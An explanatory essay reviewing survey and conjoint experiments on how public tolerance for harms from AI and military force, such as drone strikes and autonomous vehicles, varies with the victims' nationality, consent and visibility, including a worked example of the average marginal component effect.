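# How public tolerance for AI risk depends on who bears the harm

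## Who bears the risk of AI, and how surveys measure tolerance

Public tolerance for AI risk is people's willingness to let an AI system operate even though it may cause a specified harm. Researchers study it mainly with polls and survey experiments, many of which vary the risk bearer, the person or group who would suffer the harm. For example, a study might describe the people killed as fellow citizens or foreigners, or as passengers who accepted a ride or bystanders on the pavement. Respondents may judge the same number of deaths differently in each case. Much of the relevant research concerns air strikes and road traffic, and the researchers often did not have AI in mind.

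The people who benefit from a use of AI, the people it endangers and the people who decide on it can all be different. Suppose an army uses AI to help choose its targets, and a family lives next door to one of them. The attacking state gains from the strike, and so do its soldiers if the strike spares them a ground assault. The family bears the risk, and the commanders who decide on the strike answer to a government that the family cannot vote out.

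When an autonomous (self-driving) vehicle passes a pedestrian, the passengers get their journey and the operator gets the fare. The pedestrian shares the danger without getting a ride, though she benefits if the vehicle is safer than the human driver it replaces. The company and the road regulator decide whether the vehicle can use the road.

Officials choose an algorithm to screen applications at a welfare agency, and it wrongly rejects a claimant who is entitled to benefits. The agency saves staff time and other claimants may get a quicker answer, but the rejected claimant goes without the money.

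In the last case, an advanced AI system causes a catastrophe that affects everyone at once. Developers and investors stand to gain the most from the system, users may gain too, and a small number of companies and governments make the decision. They are at risk themselves, along with billions of people who have no part in the decision.

### What tolerance is, and what gets confused with it

Tolerance differs from perceived risk, which is a belief about how likely and how bad a harm would be. Someone may think autonomous vehicles are fairly safe and still want them off the road because pedestrians had no say, or think they are considerably dangerous and accept them for their benefits. Tolerance also differs from trust, which is the expectation that the company or agency behind a system will act competently and honestly. Willingness to use a product concerns only one's own conduct, and a person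 who would never get into a driverless taxi may not want to stop others from using one. Asking people in a poll how worried they are about AI therefore measures something close to perceived risk, not what they would permit.

The features of the risk bearer that matter most here are nationality, consent and visibility. Nationality means whether the person is a compatriot or a foreigner, and consent means whether they agreed to the risk. Visibility means whether the people judging the risk can see the victim, in person or in pictures, or know only the number of victims.

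Outside the laboratory, these features tend to occur together. A family near the target of a strike is foreign and did not consent to the risk, and the public in the attacking country will probably never see them. A passenger in a driverless taxi at home is usually a compatriot, chose the ride, and may appear in the local news after a crash. If people accept the strike more readily than the taxi, the reason could be any of these differences, or the difference between war and traffic. Scholars of war disagree about what causes this kind of gap. Some attribute it to indifference towards foreigners, some to an interest in winning and protecting one's own soldiers, and some to general rules about harming civilians.

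Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, call features that vary together in this way "aliased". Their example is an earlier experiment with a news story about an immigrant, who was Russian in some versions and Mexican in others. The face, name and country of birth all changed together, and readers could infer education, language and religion from them. The experiment could show that the combination mattered, but not which part of it did. Leaving a feature out does not solve the problem, because respondents make their own assumptions about it. A respondent who learns only that the victims would be foreigners may well picture people in a war zone whom nobody consulted. To isolate the effect of nationality, a survey must also state whether the victims consented.

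### Vignette and conjoint experiments

A vignette experiment is a survey in which respondents read versions of a story that differ in a single passage. A computer randomly assigns each respondent one version, and everyone answers the same question. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the average answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the altered passage.

In *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, Dill and Schubiger (2021) began their survey by telling 3,000 American adults that the United States had invaded Esor, an invented country whose government harboured terrorists. In one version, the terrorists were about to launch a major attack on the United States. In another, intelligence services had no sign of any such plan, and a control version didn't mention whether an attack was planned. Respondents then rated their support for the invasion on a seven-point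 scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. Compared with the control version, the imminent attack raised support by 0.154, and being told there was no sign of an attack lowered it by 0.098.

This works well for one feature. Testing nationality, consent and visibility together, with two values each, would take eight versions of the story, and adding more features would soon make the number unmanageable. A conjoint experiment avoids this problem by asking survey respondents to choose between or rate options whose features all vary at random.

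In *A Matter of Principle*, Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026) used a conjoint experiment to study American support for a military rescue. They first told 3,360 US citizens about the Braam, an invented minority whose own government threatened them with ethnic cleansing. Respondents then saw two possible rescue strategies, each with four features: how many of the Braam consented, how many Braam civilians would die, how many civilians of the ethnic majority would die, and how likely the operation was to succeed. A computer picked each value at random, independently of the others. For example, one strategy might have a 95 percent chance of success, 200 deaths in each group and the consent of almost all the Braam, while the other had a 65 percent chance of success, no Braam deaths, 20 deaths in the majority and the consent of just under half the Braam. Respondents chose the strategy they supported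 more (the forced choice), then rated their support for each from 1 to 5 (the rating). Each respondent did this for five pairs.

Because the draws are independent, strong consent appears with heavy casualties about as often as with none, so neither is a proxy for the other. A conjoint about AI could likewise present foreigners who agreed to a risk and compatriots who did not. Conjoints are less suited to testing the effect of a victim's visibility. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, point out that most conjoints present their features as written entries in a table, and that nobody knows how closely people's judgments of these entries match their judgments of the same facts in a more realistic form. Reading that a victim appeared on television is a poor substitute for seeing the victim, so a vignette with a photograph or film is probably better for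 studying visibility.

### The average marginal component effect

Even a large conjoint covers only a small part of the possible combinations. Bansak and his co-authors ran one on imaginary presidential candidates with ten features, which allowed 233,280 different candidates, while their 503 respondents judged 15,090. Comparing one exact combination with another is hopeless with such data. Researchers instead estimate the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in support when one feature of an option changes, taken over all values of the other features. In the notation of *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), it can be written as

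$$\text{AMCE}_j(\ell,\ell_0)=\sum_{a_{-j}}\left[\bar{Y}(\ell,a_{-j})-\bar{Y}(\ell_0,a_{-j})\right]\pi_{-j}(a_{-j})$$

Here *j* is the feature of interest, ℓ is the value under study, and ℓ₀ is the baseline value. One combination of all the other features is written *a*₋ⱼ, and π₋ⱼ is the probability that the design produces it. Ȳ is the average answer, either the share of respondents who choose the option or its mean rating. For each combination of the other features, the formula finds how much support changes when only feature *j* moves from its baseline. It then averages these changes, giving more weight to combinations that the survey shows more often.

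In an invented example, a survey asks about AI-steered cargo drones that sometimes crash. The people living under the route are either the respondent's compatriots or foreigners, and they either agreed to the flights or were never asked. A computer picks either option in each pair with equal probability. The answers are as follows.

| People under the route | Consent | Share of times chosen | Mean rating (1 to 7) |
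|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigners | Agreed | 70% | 4.6 |
| Compatriots | Agreed | 64% | 4.4 |
| Foreigners | Not asked | 40% | 3.0 |
| Compatriots | Not asked | 26% | 2.4 |

In the forced choice, moving the risk from compatriots to foreigners raises the chance that respondents choose a route by 6 percentage points when the people agreed and by 14 when nobody asked them. Both cases are equally common, so the AMCE of nationality is 10 points. In practice, researchers can estimate it more simply by comparing average choice rates. Respondents chose routes passing over foreigners 55 percent of the time and routes passing over compatriots 45 percent of the time, which also gives a difference of 10 points. The AMCE of consent is the average of 30 and 38, or 34 points.

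The ratings work the same way. Nationality adds 0.2 points with consent and 0.6 without, an average of 0.4 on the seven-point scale. Dividing that by 6, the scale's range, gives about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average effect of consent is 1.8 points, or 0.30 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Forced choices and ratings are not interchangeable as measures of tolerance. A forced choice makes every respondent pick one of two options, so the average option is chosen half the time whatever people think of drones. In the example, respondents chose the route over foreigners whom nobody had asked 40 percent of the time, because the alternative seemed worse, yet they gave it a mean rating of 3.0, below the midpoint of 4. A forced choice shows which features make an option more or less acceptable than its rival, but only a rating, or a direct question about whether to allow something at all, comes close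 to measuring tolerance itself.

The choice of measure can also change which factor appears more important. In the experiment on the Braam, moving from almost no consent to almost full consent raised the chance that respondents chose a strategy by 19 percentage points, while 2,000 deaths among the Braam instead of none lowered it by 24. On the rating scale from 0 to 1, consent raised ratings by 0.12 and the deaths lowered them by 0.11.

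### Limits of these methods

Dill and colleagues warn that the size of each effect depends on the values used in the design, and that with fewer expected deaths, consent might have had a larger effect than casualties. Such figures therefore do not show that consent weighs about as much as 2,000 lives. Effect sizes also depend on how often each value appears. If three quarters of the drone routes had crossed land where people agreed, the same ratings would give nationality an AMCE of 0.3 instead of 0.4. So comparing effects across studies is risky unless they use similar values with similar frequencies.

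The answers are also hypothetical, and checks against real behaviour have given mixed results. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared survey answers with real votes in Switzerland, where until 2003 some towns voted by secret ballot on individual applications for citizenship. Voters had a leaflet listing each applicant's attributes, such as age, origin and education. They rejected applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia 15 to 19 percentage points more often than comparable applicants from the Netherlands. The researchers later showed invented applicants with the same attributes to 1,979 citizens of those towns. The conjoint with paired applicants was the most accurate, with estimates on average within 2 percentage points of the effects in the real votes. Vignettes underestimated the effects,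 which is a reason for caution when a vignette experiment finds no effect.

Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, found a much worse match between survey answers and behavior. They sent 3,002 fictitious apprenticeship applications to German employers, and eight weeks later asked the same employers to judge nearly identical profiles in a survey, which 480 completed. A Turkish name lowered the rate of real invitations by 7 points but made no difference in the survey. An unfinished spell at college had no clear effect on real invitations but carried a 5-point penalty in the survey, so embarrassment about prejudice cannot fully explain the mismatch.

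Möller and Petzold (2026), in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, describe the results of such checks as highly mixed and look to social norms and costs for an explanation. Cost seems a plausible part of it. A Swiss voter with a leaflet did almost what a survey respondent does, at no expense to herself, whereas an employer who invites an applicant commits time and money. Tolerating an AI system mostly means approving or disapproving from a distance, which is closer to the Swiss vote. Even Forster and Neugebauer would keep using vignettes to study attitudes and moral judgements. But neither check concerned AI or deadly risk, and survey answers are a weak basis for predicting who will protest against a system or refuse to use it.

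Surveys may also understate compatriot preference, the tendency to give more weight to harm to one's fellow citizens than to equal harm to foreigners, because few people like to tell a researcher that a foreign life counts for less. A conjoint offers some cover, since a respondent who picks the option that endangers foreigners can point to another feature as her reason. Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto (2022), in *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?*, tested this by comparing an ordinary conjoint with one in which the two options differ only in the sensitive feature. Bansak and colleagues took early evidence from that project as a sign that the cover works, though it may not always. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, caution that common remedies for dishonest answers can confuse respondents or make a topic seem more sensitive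 than before. Carelessness also distorts results. King (2024), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, drew on more than 13 surveys with 9,472 respondents and found a great deal of error in conjoint answers, enough to bias estimates that ignore it.

Finally, an average can conceal opposing preferences. The AMCE of 0.4 for nationality in the drone example could arise if everyone slightly preferred routes that put the risk on foreigners. It could also arise if 70 percent of respondents rated those routes 0.5 lower, perhaps because foreigners have no vote on the matter, and the other 30 percent rated them 2.5 higher. A positive AMCE therefore doesn't prove majority support, even when every respondent answers rationally, as Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*

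Researchers can look for such splits by computing the AMCE separately for each group. In the candidate experiment, supporting a path to citizenship for all unauthorised immigrants without a criminal record, rather than for none, raised a candidate's chances by 18 points among Democrats and lowered them by 11 among Republicans. An overall average can easily hide the views of a small group. If benefit claimants make up 5 percent of a sample and rate a welfare algorithm 2 points lower than everyone else does, they lower the overall mean by only 0.1. A survey meant to learn what claimants want therefore has to recruit enough of them to report their answers separately.

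## The view that people discount harm to foreigners

One explanation for unequal tolerance is that people give less weight to the lives of foreigners. Twenty deaths in an air strike would then matter less to respondents if the dead were Afghans than if they were compatriots. Stephen Roblin calls this the "tribal public" account in a Cornell dissertation described in Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon?* The social psychologists who hold this view attribute indifference to foreign civilians to in-group bias, the tendency to favour members of one's own group, and doubt that calculations about winning the war play much part.

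Yagil Levy argues in *Whose Life Is Worth More?* that states also rank lives, developing a "death hierarchy" of their own soldiers, their own civilians and the enemy's civilians. Changing the risk to one group changes the risk to the others. For example, an army that shells a village instead of sending in infantry protects its soldiers but endangers the villagers. A public that ranks lives in the same order would have little reason to object.

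If the view is right, changing the victims' nationality and nothing else should change how readily people accept their deaths.

### American, Afghan and Indian victims

Scott Sagan of Stanford University and Benjamin Valentino of Dartmouth College tested this view in *Weighing Lives in War* (2020). They asked Americans to consider a fictional US attack on an important military target in Afghanistan, and compared reactions when the collateral deaths were American, Afghan or from a neutral country, India. Respondents were significantly more willing to accept the deaths of foreigners than those of Americans. They also accepted Afghan deaths more readily than Indian ones.

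The experiment also covered risks to soldiers. Commanders can often spare civilians by exposing their own troops to more danger, and respondents were less willing to accept this for the sake of foreign civilians than for American ones. The soldiers were American in both cases, so a wish to protect the troops cannot by itself explain the difference.

Respondents who viewed the United States more favourably than other nations accepted more foreign deaths. This link is weaker evidence because researchers cannot assign national pride at random, and proud respondents may differ from others in their politics. Petrova (2026) reports in *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* on a study in which conservatives accepted unintended civilian deaths more readily than liberals did. The gap was the same whether the war involved real adversaries, strategic partners or invented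 nations. If conservatives also tend to rate their own country above others, some of the apparent effect of pride may come from a greater readiness to accept civilian deaths, whatever the victims' nationality.

Many of Sagan and Valentino's respondents recognised that valuing compatriots' lives far above foreign lives is "morally problematic", but they were evidently not too embarrassed to show this preference in a survey.

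### How large the discount is

Sagan and Valentino describe three earlier experiments in *Use of force*, an essay for the website OpenGlobalRights. They ran the experiments in August 2014 on a large, representative sample of Americans. In one, respondents read that the United States had found a Taliban chemical weapons laboratory in an Afghan village. An artillery strike would kill 200 Afghan civilians without endangering any US troops. A house-to-house assault would kill no civilians, but 5 to 50 US soldiers would die, depending on the version of the story. The assault was preferred by 50.5 percent of respondents when 5 soldiers would die, but nearly three quarters preferred the artillery strike when 50 would die.

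These answers imply rough weights for the two kinds of victim. Suppose a respondent cares only about the number of deaths, and counts an Afghan civilian as *w* and an American soldier as 1. If the artillery spares *n* soldiers, she prefers it when

$$200\,w < n, \qquad \text{that is, when } w < \frac{n}{200}$$

The threshold is 1/40 for 5 soldiers and 1/4 for 50. About half the respondents gave an Afghan civilian less than a fortieth of a soldier's weight, about a quarter gave between a fortieth and a quarter, and somewhat more than a quarter gave a higher weight. Anyone who weighed all the lives equally would have chosen the assault in every version. This calculation is crude because respondents may also have considered which attack was more likely to succeed, but it suggests that people disagree widely about how much a foreign life counts. In *Not Just a War Theory*, an article on the same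 principles of just war, Sagan and Valentino conclude that most Americans will risk some soldiers' deaths to avert a larger number of foreign civilian deaths, but are strongly biased towards protecting the soldiers.

Another of the 2014 experiments involved no danger to US troops. Participants chose between two strikes on a village where Taliban leaders were meeting: a small one with a 45 percent chance of success and 20 civilian deaths, and a large one with a 90 percent chance of success and 200 civilian deaths. In one version, the leaders were low-ranking and killing them would have little effect on the war, but 44 percent of participants still preferred the large strike. They accepted 180 more Afghan deaths for a minor military gain, which is hard to explain unless they gave those deaths little weight.

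The most extreme figures come from *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Polls had shown falling approval of President Truman's decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but Sagan and Valentino argued that these polls were misleading because they did not make respondents choose between using the bomb and risking US soldiers' lives, as Truman had to. Their survey posed this choice in a hypothetical military confrontation with Iran. A majority of respondents would approve of using nuclear weapons first, killing as many as two million Iranian civilians, if they believed that this would save 20,000 US soldiers, a ratio of 100 civilians killed for each soldier saved.

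Carpenter and Montgomery later repeated a key question from the Iran study, with variations of their own. They found that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians and concluded that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in a real situation.

Neither the 2014 experiments nor the Iran study shows how much of the discount is due to nationality, because all the civilians at risk were foreigners. The 2014 experiments also made respondents choose between two attacks, so they cannot show whether respondents would have accepted either one. OpenGlobalRights' *No, Americans don't support airstrikes that kill civilians* reports a YouGov poll that asked a more direct question. It surveyed 3,000 US adults, 2,000 of whom represented the general population, and explained that US airstrikes protect American lives but also kill some civilians. The article concludes that Americans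 do not support airstrikes that kill civilians, even when the targets are terrorists. So people can discount foreign lives heavily when they must choose between two attacks, and still reject such attacks in principle.

### Soldiers' lives against foreign civilians' lives

The choice between protecting soldiers and protecting foreign civilians often comes up during combat. Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2023), in *Inconstant Care*, note that the US-led coalition killed about 1,000 civilians in Afghanistan in 2019 and 2020, despite extensive efforts to avoid it. Air operations planned in advance rarely kill many civilians. Strikes to rescue troops under fire are much more dangerous for civilians, as is ground fighting in populated areas. International law requires soldiers to take "constant care" to spare civilians, but lawyers disagree about how much danger soldiers must accept to do so.

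The three researchers used survey experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel to find out whom people would rather protect. They tested three possible reasons why individuals differed: self-interest (someone with a son in the army has a personal reason to favour force protection), whether respondents thought that soldiers had consented to risk their lives, and nationalism. Nationalism and beliefs about consent explained the differences.

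Israelis were significantly more likely than Americans or Britons to put their own soldiers ahead of foreign civilians. They were also more nationalistic and less inclined to think that soldiers consent to the danger. The difference in beliefs about consent likely arises because Israel drafts most of its soldiers, whereas American and British soldiers volunteer.

The role of consent complicates the view that people discount harm to foreigners. Someone who values every life equally could still think that volunteer soldiers have accepted a danger that conscripts and villagers have not. The more conscription explains the difference between countries, the less that difference reveals about attitudes to foreigners. Other causes are also hard to rule out with only three countries. For example, Israel's wars take place close to home, and Israelis may feel more threatened by them.

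### Foreigners and enemies

Sagan and Valentino found that Americans cared less about Afghan victims than about Indian ones. Because both groups are foreign, the gap suggests that association with an enemy matters as well as citizenship. Afghans live in the country where the war takes place, and some respondents may have held them partly responsible for the Taliban.

Another of the 2014 experiments supports this explanation, since all its victims were Afghan but their support for the Taliban varied. Respondents chose between a small airstrike on a chemical weapons facility, which would kill 20 villagers and had a 45 percent chance of success, and a large one, which would kill 500 and had a 90 percent chance. They were significantly more likely to choose the large strike when told that the villagers supported the Taliban than when told that they opposed it. In a further version, the large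 strike would deliberately hit civilian homes to warn other villages against supporting the Taliban. Respondents were no less likely to choose it, and nearly two thirds did.

Many respondents seem to have cared less about a villager's death if she sympathized politically with the Taliban, even though that did not make her a combatant. A comparison between Afghan and American victims therefore reflects at least two things, nationality and sympathy with the enemy, and probably exaggerates how much people favor their compatriots. Comparing Indians with Americans is better, because neither group is on the enemy's side.

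Even the gap between Afghans and Indians could have other causes. The two groups differ in religion and in their countries' relations with the United States. Respondents might also picture the Indians as visiting engineers or aid workers and the Afghans as villagers who shelter fighters. Adding victims from a neutral, mostly Muslim country, such as Bangladesh, would help separate the effect of religion from that of association with the enemy. Alliances can also matter. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Coverage of Civilian Casualties in Allied Countries Boosts Support for U.S. Involvement* reports that news of civilian deaths raises American support for involvement in a war only when the victims come from an allied country.

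A CBS News poll during Barack Obama's presidency compared support for drone attacks on foreign and American suspects. Bouie's *American Voters and the Drone War* reports that 71 percent of Americans favoured drone attacks on suspected terrorists. Support was weaker when the suspects were American citizens, and fell to a plurality among Democrats and independents. Since the targets were suspected terrorists in both cases, citizenship itself appears to affect support. However, respondents may have been thinking of American citizens' constitutional claim to a trial rather than valuing their lives more.

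The accidental killing of an American does not necessarily turn the public against drones. In April 2015, Obama apologised for a CIA strike in Pakistan that had killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Within days, the Associated Press (2015) and the polling firm GfK asked Americans about using drones against terrorists, and 6 in 10 favoured it while 13 percent opposed it. This is some evidence against the view that people tolerate such strikes only because the victims are foreign. But the question was about drones in general, and respondents might have answered differently if it had named Weinstein.

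### Dislike of outsiders

People might discount harm to foreigners because they dislike or look down on them. If so, we should expect them to also discount harm to compatriots they see as outsiders. In *Whose lives matter?*, Hua and Jamieson (2022) ran a survey experiment that varied the names of American soldiers killed in a conflict to suggest different racial backgrounds. News of any soldier's death made respondents more supportive of the conflict, but support for escalating it rose only when the dead had Pakistani or African American names.

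Hua and Jamieson conclude that people are less averse to casualties from outside their own racial group. If they are right, people do not always give equal weight to the lives of fellow citizens, and they may discount foreign lives as part of a wider tendency to discount people who seem different. But respondents who want to escalate a war after a soldier's death may instead be angry on his behalf, which would mean that the Pakistani and African American soldiers aroused more concern. Asking respondents how many further deaths in the same unit would be acceptable could distinguish indifference from anger.

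Evidence also suggests that Americans object when war casualties fall unequally among their compatriots. *Reassessing American Casualty Sensitivity*, a 2014 study of inequality and war casualties, concludes that making Americans more aware of this inequality could significantly strengthen the limits public opinion places on military action.

Studies differ on whether prejudice affects how people respond to harm to foreigners. *More Equal than Others*, a preprint on American attitudes to invaded countries, used AI-generated images to vary the race of an imaginary country's people. White Americans gave less support to an invaded country if most of its people were Arab or Asian, but not if most were Black. In a conjoint experiment, respondents generally sided with the invaded country, but this support weakened and sometimes disappeared when its people belonged to a racial or religious out-group.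 By contrast, in experiments in the United States and Britain, Johns and Davies found that the religion of civilians killed by Western military action made hardly any difference to people's aversion to the deaths.

The two studies' results may conflict because one measured willingness to help an invaded country and the other measured willingness to excuse one's own army for killing civilians. People may hold themselves to a stricter standard when their own side does the killing. The images in *More Equal than Others* also affected how strong respondents thought a country was, so a lower willingness to help may partly reflect a judgement about whether help would work.

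### A moral defence of compatriot preference

Favouring compatriots need not involve any dislike of foreigners. A parent who feeds her own children first does not think that other people's children matter less, and many people believe that states owe special duties to their citizens. Bazargan-Forward (2018), in *Weighing Lives in War* (a philosophical article that shares its main title with Sagan and Valentino's), argues that an army deciding whether an operation would cause too much harm should partially discount the lives of enemy civilians relative to those of its own. His reason is that civilians of a country fighting a just war transfer their right of self-defence to their army, which may then weigh their lives more heavily because it acts on their behalf. He argues against other philosophers who hold that enemy civilians should count for more than domestic ones.

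An obvious objection is that people can only hand over rights they have. If a woman under attack may not push a bystander into the line of fire to save herself, she cannot authorise an army to do it for her. Bazargan-Forward's defenders could answer that collateral deaths are a side effect of defence, not a means to it. Self-defence may permit some risk to bystanders, and the dispute would then be over how much. Even then, the argument supports only a partial discount in a just war, and a weight of one fortieth or one hundredth would need a much stronger argument.

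This argument also does not fit everything that respondents do. Neither Afghans nor Indians have entrusted their defence to the US army, so this argument alone gives the army no reason to value Indian lives more than Afghan lives. A villager's opinion of the Taliban and an American soldier's race should not matter either. The respondents who called their own preference morally problematic also do not sound like people acting on a principle, though they may have objected only to valuing compatriots *much* more highly and thought a modest preference justified.

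Duties and dislike probably both play a part, and measures of national pride do not separate them well. A respondent can rate her country above others because she is especially fond of it or because she thinks little of the rest. Sambanis and Lee call these motives "ingroup love" and "outgroup hate", and designed an experiment to see which grows when Americans face a threat from abroad. Researchers studying collateral deaths could likewise ask respondents separately how warmly they feel towards their own country and towards the victims' country.

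Researchers can also separate the two explanations by changing whose army is attacking. Suppose American respondents read about an Afghan government operation that will kill either Afghan or Indian civilians. Respondents who believe governments have special duties to their own citizens should allow the Afghan government to favour Afghans, just as they would allow the American government to favour Americans, while those who think less of Afghans should still prefer to spare the Indians.

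For uses of AI outside war, varying who is responsible for the risk would be more informative. Bazargan-Forward's argument applies to an army that uses AI to select targets while defending its own people. It does not apply to a company that tests its autonomous vehicles in a foreign city, since nobody has entrusted their self-defence to the company. A vignette could describe the same trial run by either the US government or a private firm, on American or foreign roads. If respondents favour compatriots just as strongly when the firm runs the trial, a belief in the duties of governments cannot be the main reason.

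The people a welfare algorithm puts at risk may all be compatriots, in which case the public has no reason to discount the harm based on nationality. The public might still be slow to object when the errors fall mainly on a racial minority, if race affects concern for these people as Hua and Jamieson think it affects concern for soldiers. This is a guess, because their experiment was about deaths in combat rather than welfare benefits.

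Researchers have begun to run experiments on public attitudes to AI in war. *Is Morality a Convenience?*, a conference paper from April 2026, examines how a sense of threat affects Americans' views of moral responsibility for civilian casualties in AI-enabled warfare. A version of the experiment that also varied the victims' nationality could show whether people discount foreign deaths more, or less, when AI helped to choose the target.

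## The view that people accept strikes that work and spare their own soldiers

A rival explanation is that people support an attack when they expect it to achieve something worthwhile with little harm to their own side, and turn against it when it looks likely to fail or to kill many of their soldiers. If this explanation is right, people should tolerate more harm abroad when machines do the dangerous work, because an attack by remote control puts none of their own soldiers at risk.

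Suppose again that a respondent counts a soldier of her own country as 1 and a foreign civilian as *w*. In the simplest version of the view, she supports an attack when

$$pB > S + wC$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *B* is what success would be worth to her, measured in soldiers' lives, and *S* and *C* are the numbers of soldiers and civilians she expects to die. Sending drones instead of soldiers avoids the *S* expected soldier deaths, so she will accept *S*/*w* more civilian deaths. If five soldiers would otherwise die, she will accept 20 more civilian deaths if she counts a civilian as a quarter of a soldier, and 200 more if she counts a civilian as a fortieth.

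A prudent public can therefore also give less weight to foreign lives, and if it gives them much less, drones become much more tempting. But the view that people are prudent also predicts that support will change with the danger to soldiers and the chance of success, even when the victims stay the same.

The idea grew out of research on American wars, which *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) reviews at length. John Mueller found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as US casualties mounted, steeply at first and then more slowly. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler argued that expectations matter more, and that Americans will tolerate heavy losses in a war they think they can win. Berinsky doubts that most people make such calculations and thinks they follow their party's leaders instead. If so, confidence in victory could result from supporting a war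 rather than cause that support. Polls taken during a war cannot easily settle this, but an experiment can, by randomly assigning the losses that participants are told to expect.

### Drones, aircraft and ground troops

Walsh and Schulzke began with a conjoint experiment in which 1,000 Americans each compared five pairs of attack plans. Each plan used a drone, an aircraft with a crew of two, or ground troops in armoured vehicles. The plans also varied in their target, their objective, the chance of success, the likelihood of civilian casualties and the reaction of international bodies. The researchers left out military casualties because a drone strike would always have had none, and they feared that respondents would notice the pattern and base their choices on it.

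Respondents were less likely to choose an attack by ground troops than one by drones, but they liked piloted aircraft about as much as drones. The chance of success and a high likelihood of civilian casualties both affected their choices more than the use of ground troops instead of drones. Republicans rated the attacks higher on average than Democrats did (4.7 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale), but both groups preferred drones to ground troops.

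To find out why, the researchers ran a vignette experiment in which the United States planned to attack al Qaeda bases in Yemen with drones, piloted aircraft or paratroopers. They used a representative sample of 1,000 adults and an online sample of 1,202. In the representative sample, the odds of giving the attack the strongest support were 28 percent lower for paratroopers than for drones. If half the respondents had given a drone attack the strongest support, for example, about 42 percent would have given it to a paratrooper attack. The gap was slightly larger in the online sample. Support for drones and piloted aircraft was again about equal, and many respondents supported the attack whichever way it was carried out.

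Respondents expected a paratrooper attack to cause many more US casualties than the other two kinds of attack, but thought all three about equally likely to succeed and to kill civilians. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that people prefer drones mainly because drones protect soldiers. The support for piloted aircraft doesn't fit this conclusion well, because conjoint respondents rated air strikes as markedly riskier for military personnel than drone strikes, yet supported the two almost equally. Perhaps the risk to a two-person crew was too small to matter to them.

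A further experiment compared different reasons for going to war, including fighting terrorists, restraining a hostile state and preventing a massacre. In every case, support was higher for using drones than for using ground troops. There were some signs that the gap was smallest for counterterrorism, as we would expect if a prudent public saw terrorism as the most serious threat and was more willing to risk soldiers against it. The gap was modest in all these experiments. Walsh and Schulzke think it could decide which side has a majority when opinion is closely divided, but would make little difference to a war that most people already favour or oppose.

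### What the word "drone" tells readers

Even this modest advantage may have little to do with soldiers' safety. Readers know that governments don't choose weapons at random, so they infer the mission from the weapon. They may suspect that a mission with paratroopers is large and could last for months, while a drone suggests a quick strike on a few known terrorists, like those they have seen in the news for years. Random assignment doesn't prevent these inferences, so the difference in support between the two groups combines the effect of the weapon with the effect of what readers infer from it.

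Walsh and Schulzke's follow-up questions rule out some of these inferences, since respondents' expectations of success and civilian deaths hardly differed between the weapons. The researchers did not ask how long respondents thought the operation would last, or whether they thought it might draw the country into a wider war.

An experiment could prevent most of these inferences by telling respondents that the weather determined whether drones or ground troops would carry out the attack. A choice based on the weather would not indicate the mission's size or importance, so readers of the drone and ground-troop versions would have reason to picture the same operation.

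Ground troops are in danger whatever the reason for sending them. So if people prefer drones because they object to losing soldiers, they should still prefer drones when the weather determines which is used. If the preference disappeared, it would more likely have come from readers' guesses about the mission. The test would need a large sample, because the gap in Walsh and Schulzke's representative sample was barely detectable before they adjusted for respondents' age, party and other characteristics. Their experiments show a small preference for drones over ground troops, but they don't show how much of it comes from concern for soldiers.

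### The moral hazard argument

Critics of drones worry more about how keeping soldiers safe affects a country's judgement than about any single strike. In insurance, moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will pay for the damage. Kaag and Kreps argue that drones have this effect on war. Citizens whose soldiers are safe may support avoidable attacks, or ones that are unlikely to succeed, because foreigners bear the consequences. The comparison arguably understates the problem, because families living under a drone's flight path, unlike insurers, don't agree to take on the risk or charge for it.

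Walsh and Schulzke tested the argument with a story about Iraqi troops defending an important bridge against militants. The United States would help with drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. Half the respondents read that the secretary of defense found the decision easy because the alternatives were unlikely to work. The other half read that the decision was difficult because the alternatives were likely to work. If moral hazard exists, good alternatives should reduce support for sending troops but make little difference to support for drones, since a drone strike puts Americans at so little risk.

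Good alternatives reduced support for all three kinds of attack. The researchers report the effects as changes in log-odds, and the last column shows them as changes in the odds of a more supportive answer.

| Attack by | Effect of good alternatives (log-odds) | Standard error | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | −0.666 | 0.200 | −49% |
| Piloted aircraft | −0.462 | 0.193 | −37% |
| Ground troops | −0.791 | 0.199 | −55% |

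Walsh and Schulzke conclude that critics have overstated the danger of moral hazard, at least in public opinion. Their results rule out its extreme form, in which people stop caring whether a drone strike is necessary, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate form. The effect for drones is 0.125 smaller than the effect for ground troops, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.28.

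The alternatives in the story were also an odd choice, because both of them, dropping weapons to the Iraqi troops or flying in more Iraqi troops, would still have left Iraqis fighting and dying at the bridge. A respondent who cared only about American lives could have chosen either one. A better test would offer negotiations that might also spare the local population, and see whether people still preferred them when a drone strike was available. Even if moral hazard did not affect the public, that would not prevent it from affecting governments that can order drone strikes without asking anyone.

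### How civilian deaths enter the calculation

If people worry about both soldiers and civilians, removing the danger to soldiers could make them less willing to accept strikes, the opposite of what critics fear. Civilian deaths would become the main human harm, and the danger to soldiers could no longer serve as the usual excuse for them. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that precise weapons also raise expectations. When those who fired a missile could have waited until the street was empty, people can easily imagine a better outcome and blame them for failing to achieve it.

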